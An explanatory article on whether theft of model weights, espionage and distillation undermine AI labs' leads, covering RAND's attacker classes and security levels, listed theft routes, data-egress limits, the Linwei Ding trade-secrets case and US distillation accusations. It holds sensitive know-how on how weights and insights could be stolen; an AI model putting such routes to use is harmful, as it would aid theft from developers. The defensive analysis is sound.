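# Do weight theft and espionage make AI labs' leads illusory?

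## What a lead is and what a thief could take

In artificial intelligence (AI), a company's lead is the time that a rival, working alone, would need to match what the company has now. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, which are some months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. Some observers argue that this lead is illusory if a foreign state can copy it, because a thief could take the product of years of work in a single theft. Others reply that copying a file does not give the thief the ability to stay ahead.

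Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "lead". A company may be ahead in its best model, in the pace of its research, or in compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. A thief who copies the best model wipes out the lead in that model at once, but if the victim's researchers work faster than the thief's, the gap opens again with the next model. The victim also keeps its compute, because data centres are physical and can't be stolen over a network.

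### How far ahead the leaders are

Researchers usually measure the lead in models by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how many days each major open-weight release trailed the first public closed model to score at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows each day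 until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 were 71 and 130 days behind at release, so the lag has risen and fallen since 2024 without closing.

The gap is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cybersecurity index for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older open-weight models itself and found a gap of four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by that measure it has narrowed.

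Other tests show different gaps. On a general index of ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of such measurements, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or otherwise, to public questions, which would mean the shorter figures understate the gap.

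A lead of a few months can be valuable. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic's lead gave defenders a head start, which a theft of the model in the first week could have ended.

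None of these gaps is quite the lead as defined above. The leading labs have stronger models than they have released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before the public date. The public gap therefore understates the lead, although rivals can have unreleased models too. The definition also specifies "working alone", whereas a measured gap reflects whatever help the followers have had, including any training on the leaders' outputs. Without that help, they might be further behind.

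The leading labs' closest competitors are each other, not open-weight developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, behind another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the record with 174 points to Astra's 169. That five-point gap is smaller than the average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models earlier in the year. A lab that is several months ahead of China can therefore have a very short lead over another American lab.

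The best figures for compute are national. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity that the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months.

The pace of research is harder to see from outside, but researchers have estimated how much compute better methods save. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites a study of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a developer whose methods are a year old needs about 2.8 times the leader's compute (2^(12/8)) to train an equally good model, and one whose methods are two years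 old needs eight times the leader's compute. By the same arithmetic, a sevenfold shortage of compute, about the ratio between the American and Chinese shares, is roughly equivalent to being nearly two years behind in methods.

### Weights, insights and outputs

A rival can take a model's weights, the know-how behind it, or the answers it gives.

With the weights, a thief can run the model at once, retrain it for new purposes and remove its restrictions. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, described them as the crown jewels of an AI company because they condense the expensive data, methods and compute that went into the model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the compute to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the compute at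 under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for models of that time, and a skilled thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Modest use is therefore cheap, but anyone who wants to serve millions of people, or run a great many copies, still has to find the data centres.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. A developer can apply it to every later model it trains, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who learned of it before publication could have made each new generation of its own models more useful, even though it would not have gained a model to deploy.

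To use a stolen insight, a thief needs compute, data and engineers good enough to apply it. A thief without them can do little except sell the secret to someone better equipped. An insight also stops giving an advantage once others discover it, which takes weeks for some insights and years for others.

The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which doesn't involve stolen insights, shows that a lab with good methods still needs a lot of compute. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, at least in part through clever methods. DeepSeek put the compute for V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts have estimated the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

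The two assets also differ in size. The weights of a leading model already filled terabytes in 2024, and a file that large is slow to move and comparatively easy to monitor. An insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The two assets overlap, however, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

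Model outputs are the easiest to get, because the developer sells them. In a practice called distillation, a rival sends a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model picks up some of the original's abilities. The rival can do this through accounts, without a break-in, but it must already have a model worth training and the compute to train it.

So stolen weights mainly affect the lead in models and stolen insights the lead in pace, while distillation lets a follower catch up in particular abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish. They base this warning on the general properties of insights and did not try to estimate how much of a lead any particular theft would erase.

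### A scale for attacks and defences

Whether a company can keep these things depends on who tries to steal them. RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with about thirty experts and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures in the table are rough upper limits for each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
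| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; the insider has far fewer resources, but legitimate access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
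| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several. The most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. OC3 is unusual in covering both a gang of professional hackers and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures differ.

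The budgets look small next to the cost of a model. An OC4 operation costs at most about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, and a state that already has the hackers and infrastructure spends less than the full amount on each new target.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes:

- SL1: the system will probably stop amateurs (OC1).
- SL2: the system will probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2).
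- SL3: the system will probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- SL4: the system will probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers (OC4).
- SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

The word "most" in these definitions refers to single operations, and a determined state can try again. If each independent attempt on a company had a one-in-twenty chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts would work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The definition of SL5 is even more tentative. In 2024 RAND judged that level out of reach for the time being, because companies would probably need help from the national security agencies and some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist.

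The upper half of the scale is also less certain than the lower half. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether a company has reached SL4.

A company can also have different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes of attack to algorithmic insights, but drew up a separate set of levels for them because a company can't confine what its researchers know to a few servers, as it can with weights. They say a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Such a company could protect its best model from most foreign intelligence services, but a departing employee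 could still take the methods used to build it.

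## How model weights could be stolen and how well they are guarded

Weights are easier to guard than methods, but a thief can still reach them in many ways. For its 2024 report, RAND listed 38 of these and asked experts how likely each was to work.

### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others were security specialists from government and industry, independent AI experts and experts on insider threats. The researchers listed an attack method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret. The list contains 38 methods in nine categories.

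| Category | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the company has not yet patched, or a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
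| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that leak from hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Plugging in a malicious device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hacking a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

Some of these methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

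The experts scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using that method is to succeed against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean the attacker would probably steal the weights of a leading lab, which has better protection than SL1.

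Eight methods scored 1 for amateurs, criminals and lone insiders (OC1 to OC3) but higher for state operations (OC4 or OC5). A company that prepares only for criminals could have no defense against any of the eight. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, and they differed most over leaking signals and access to large stocks of zero-days. The scores are therefore least certain for foreign intelligence services, the attackers that matter most to a national lead.

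Closing one route does not make up for leaving another open. A company that spends heavily on stopping hackers is no safer from an engineer who takes a bribe. If a company completely blocked eight of the nine categories of attack, but an attack in the ninth worked half the time, spending more on the other eight would not lower the thief's chance of success.

Adding layers of defence along the same route makes theft less likely. If each layer fails half the time, independently of the rest, an attacker gets through two layers one time in four and eight layers one time in 256. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since an attacker who takes over one administrator's account may get through several of them.

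### From level 3 to level 5

RAND's benchmarks for the higher security levels add layers and also cover more routes.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Storage of weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network |
| Access | Restricted software interfaces; approval by several people | Specialised hardware at every external interface | Supervision of everyone who enters |
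| Staff | A programme to detect insiders | A more advanced programme, with occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Supply chain as secure as the company itself | Audited hardware; only approved software | Products made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

At SL3 the company assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. It lets fewer people access the weights and makes them use interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

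At SL4 the company builds protections into hardware at critical points rather than relying on software alone, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. One protection is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

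SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible", is difficult in large part because AI companies earn money by letting customers reach their models over the internet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore isolates the weights, except for the copies that serve customers. To protect those copies, RAND recommended developing new sealed devices, similar to the ones that hold encryption keys.

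Whether leads can last depends partly on which experts are right about SL4 and SL5. A lab can secure its weights with existing methods if the optimists are right that SL3 is enough, but if the pessimists are right, no amount of spending will protect it from a state that makes the theft a top priority.

### How the size of the file helps the defender

The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some called these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

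A simple calculation shows the appeal. The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For an illustrative model of 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes):

- At 100 megabytes a second, the file leaves in under 6 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 23 days.
- At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years.

At 250 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take about 93 days, which equals the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on 3 December 2026. By the time the thief had the whole file, a comparable model might be free to download. Compression methods from research would shorten all these times.

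The limit also has to leave room for the model's legitimate answers. If a token takes up about four bytes, 10 kilobytes a second carries 2,500 tokens a second, which might be enough for a small research group. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 users needs 20 megabytes a second. A thief who could use that whole connection would copy the 2-terabyte file in about 28 hours. A strict limit suits a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers much better than one that it sells to the public. A limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the company needs physical security too.

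At least one leading lab uses such limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary" controls on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. They are among more than 100 security controls, which Anthropic aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

### Where the labs stand in December 2026

The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

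Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can't easily see how many people can reach the weights or how the hardware limits the weights' movement. An outside assessor could miss a weakness as easily as a strong protection.

However, Anthropic's own account agrees with the assessments on the main point. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, says Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine new zero-days, and Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. So the dispute is over whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, and the company does not claim SL4.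 The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner and consists mainly of the newspaper's sources, Rosen's judgement and a rival's remark about the whole industry.

Part of the uncertainty about SL3 concerns insiders, whom that level is supposed to stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's policy as covering "basic insider risk" but not insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. A company can therefore meet its own standard without stopping every insider.

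Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version withholds caveats about six of the controls and doesn't identify which six. This keeps useful information from attackers but also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

A lab's security also depends on the companies whose computers it uses. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the compute provider that hosts them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop corporate spies at those providers. This is an outsider's inference, but Anthropic itself expects defence to get harder, partly because it keeps adding compute from providers whose security varies.

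Anthropic also argues that AI models' hacking abilities are improving faster than defences, and that blocking distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024, so they don't reflect what attackers can do with 2026 models.

An incident in September 2026 showed how such models help small teams. Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards because they find flaws before criminals do. Entering part of a company's network is only one step towards stealing its weights, but the break-in is a reason to doubt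 that only large, well-funded groups can get past a leading lab's outer defences.

Another incident shows the difference between using a model without permission and stealing it. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the problem in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, and that nobody took the weights. Anthropic could end the contractors' access because the model was on servers it controlled, but it could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

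Rosen recommends cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and the government should require it. Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy.

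### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 available to leading labs by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and developing chips. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security.

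Isolating a model conflicts with serving it to the public, so the standard focuses on models that a lab uses internally. Its main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does. Such a model can run on a network with no outside connections.

Within that network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, where only approved and digitally signed software can run. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. This limit is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. It works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A lab can keep those outputs small, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answers. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical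 media.

The standard also covers more than RAND's report did, including research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and model outputs that a rival could use for distillation. It sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Two people must approve critical operations on the protected models.

Several parts of the plan may not work. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encryption can secure long-distance links against states. If encryption can't, labs may be unable to train one model across several distant sites. Commercial AI chips also aren't secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical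 attacks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted an analysis of data-centre security in response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The law firm Wiley described the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (August 2026).

### The record of thefts

Despite these weaknesses, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Faisal's account of the December 2026 assessments also describes a risk of theft but no actual case.

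In two well-known leaks, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break through a lab's defences. The weights of Meta's Llama appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with outside researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counted one of these, and arguably both, as irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Both leaks also made the weights available to everyone, whereas a state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself.

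The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen model weights than that states haven't. Criminals would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either could expose the theft. States have good reason to stay quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Most advanced intrusions also go undiscovered for years.

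The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of any public report lowers that chance to about 9%. If only one in ten would have, the chance falls only to about 47%. The experts' experience suggests that the true figure is closer to one in ten, but they were speaking of state hacking in general. A theft of weights might be easier to notice because the files are so large.

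In December 2026, the best Chinese models still trailed the leading American models by about three months. This suggests that no Chinese company was openly offering a stolen copy of the newest American model, though a government could be running one in secret.

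## What has been taken so far: documents, know-how and model outputs

No theft of a leading lab's weights has been publicly confirmed, but insiders and rivals have taken other things. An engineer at Google copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers, and a jury and a judge have weighed the evidence in that case. The US government also accuses six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. The case against them rests mainly on statements by the US government and American AI companies.

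### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and Ding helped write the software that made them run efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential files on the chips, machines and software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

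On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google account. By the time he stopped in the spring of 2023, he had transferred 1,255 documents containing about 14,000 pages in total, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

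Prosecutors said more than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the secrets covered: Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list does not include model weights.

While he was copying the files, Ding was looking for work in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing AI supercomputers, and that November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. A company document said about Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

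Google had controls that should have caught Ding. It logged uploads, limited network access for staff travelling in China, and had an alert for employees whose badge and laptop appeared to be in different places. However, according to The Wire China's account of the trial, a Google security employee testified that copying text through the Notes app removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. In December 2023, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California while Ding was in China, and Google did not notice the mismatch.

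Google noticed a new batch of uploads that month. When an investigator contacted Ding, he said he was not planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, after Ding had resigned, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google searched its records only after this tip, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

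A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 a new indictment raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

Ding's lawyers argued that he had taken notes for his own career and had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. They also said that many of the documents were hardly secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors replied that the files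 would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions, acquitting him on those counts, but upheld the seven for theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge said nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. The judge said Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after he had finished the uploads. The same ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

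On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, which had backed Zhisuan, and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

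The case is strong evidence that insiders can get material out. An employee with ordinary access removed files for about a year from a company with extensive monitoring, and the company discovered the full extent of the theft only because of a tip. Similar thefts could easily have gone unnoticed.

The Ding case is much weaker evidence that theft erases a lead. Zhisuan had two full-time employees besides Ding, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. They said he had shown MiraclePlus a video of himself explaining technology Google had built. But nothing made public shows that a rival used what Ding took to train a better model or build a working supercomputer. Even with complete designs, a rival would have had to make or buy thousands of chips.

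### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his staff about Google's internal library, and whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". That overstates what the law allows, since a trade secret can remain protected even if an employee carries it only in memory. In practice, though, a company can't search an employee's memory the way it can search a laptop.

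RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 ways to steal them, compared with 38 for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six that matter mainly for insights:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
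- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned

The study's twenty experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. This includes bribery, blackmail and coaxing information out of people who don't realise its value. Employees can also give secrets away by accident, at a conference or a party. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

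In October 2026 a court kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors argued that the engineer had ties to Saudi Arabia. The accusation is unproven. A microphone in such a room could pick up research plans but could not copy model weights.

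Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but do little to protect know-how. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte model would take years to transfer, while 14,000 pages of plain text, at about 3 kilobytes a page, would take 70 minutes. Ding's screenshots would have taken longer than plain text, but far less time than the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up secrets so that few people know all of them. Each of their levels of protection for insights adds to the one below.

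| Level | Sharing of research | Rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only with the teams that need it | Security training; formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Defined compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Limits on foreign travel and remote work; duty to report relationships; review of publications |
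| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style vetting; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

These rules hinder research in a way that rules for weights mostly don't. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict compartments make that harder. A lab that adopted level 5 might protect its lead in know-how but produce new know-how more slowly. The experts agreed that strong protection is expensive but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the expense.

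Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight can help a thief build later models, but only until a better technique replaces it or rivals discover it for themselves.

Competitors can learn some of a company's insights from its products. Once a company sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, competitors can see that the idea works and try to reproduce it. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product, so theft makes the most difference for secrets of this kind.

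If better methods still halve the compute needed about every eight months, an insight that saves a fifth of the compute is worth roughly two and a half months of average progress (8 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 2.6). A thief would need several such insights to catch up by a year, and would gain less from any that were about to become public.

### Staff who change companies

Know-how also spreads without theft when researchers change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Employees may take their general skills and experience to a new job but not their former employer's trade secrets, and the line between the two is often unclear.

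In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. Such claims are hard to prove without evidence of copied files like those in Ding's case, because an engineer can use a method from memory at a new company.

Engineers who change companies probably narrow the gaps among American labs more than the gap with China, since changing jobs within one city is easier than moving abroad. Some know-how also loses value outside the company that produced it. A recruiter told Ding that one potential employer had doubts about him because Google builds most of its own systems, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

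### What the US government says about distillation

Distillation is a normal technique that developers often use on their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They said the companies had done this in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

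American labs restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market intermediaries that hid their identity. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They spread their requests across many of these routes so that no single provider would see the whole pattern.

The accused include the developers of the strongest open-weight models. The agencies say Moonshot AI used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier relative of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also accuse Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, of distilling OpenAI and Anthropic models.

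The agencies claim that distillation gave the companies "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but their summary gives no figure for the time saved. They also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

In April 2026 a White House memo described "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mostly in China. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company said the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web training data could include text written by other AI systems.

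### How much distillation explains

The best-supported claim is that Chinese companies used American models on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said so earlier that year, naming companies that included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The two labs are in a good position to know because they can see the traffic on their own servers. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the traffic.

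It is less certain which models the companies trained on the answers. The agencies list the American models DeepSeek allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but not the records that connect the answers to its training runs. They also include GPT-5 among the sources for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 can't have been a source for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

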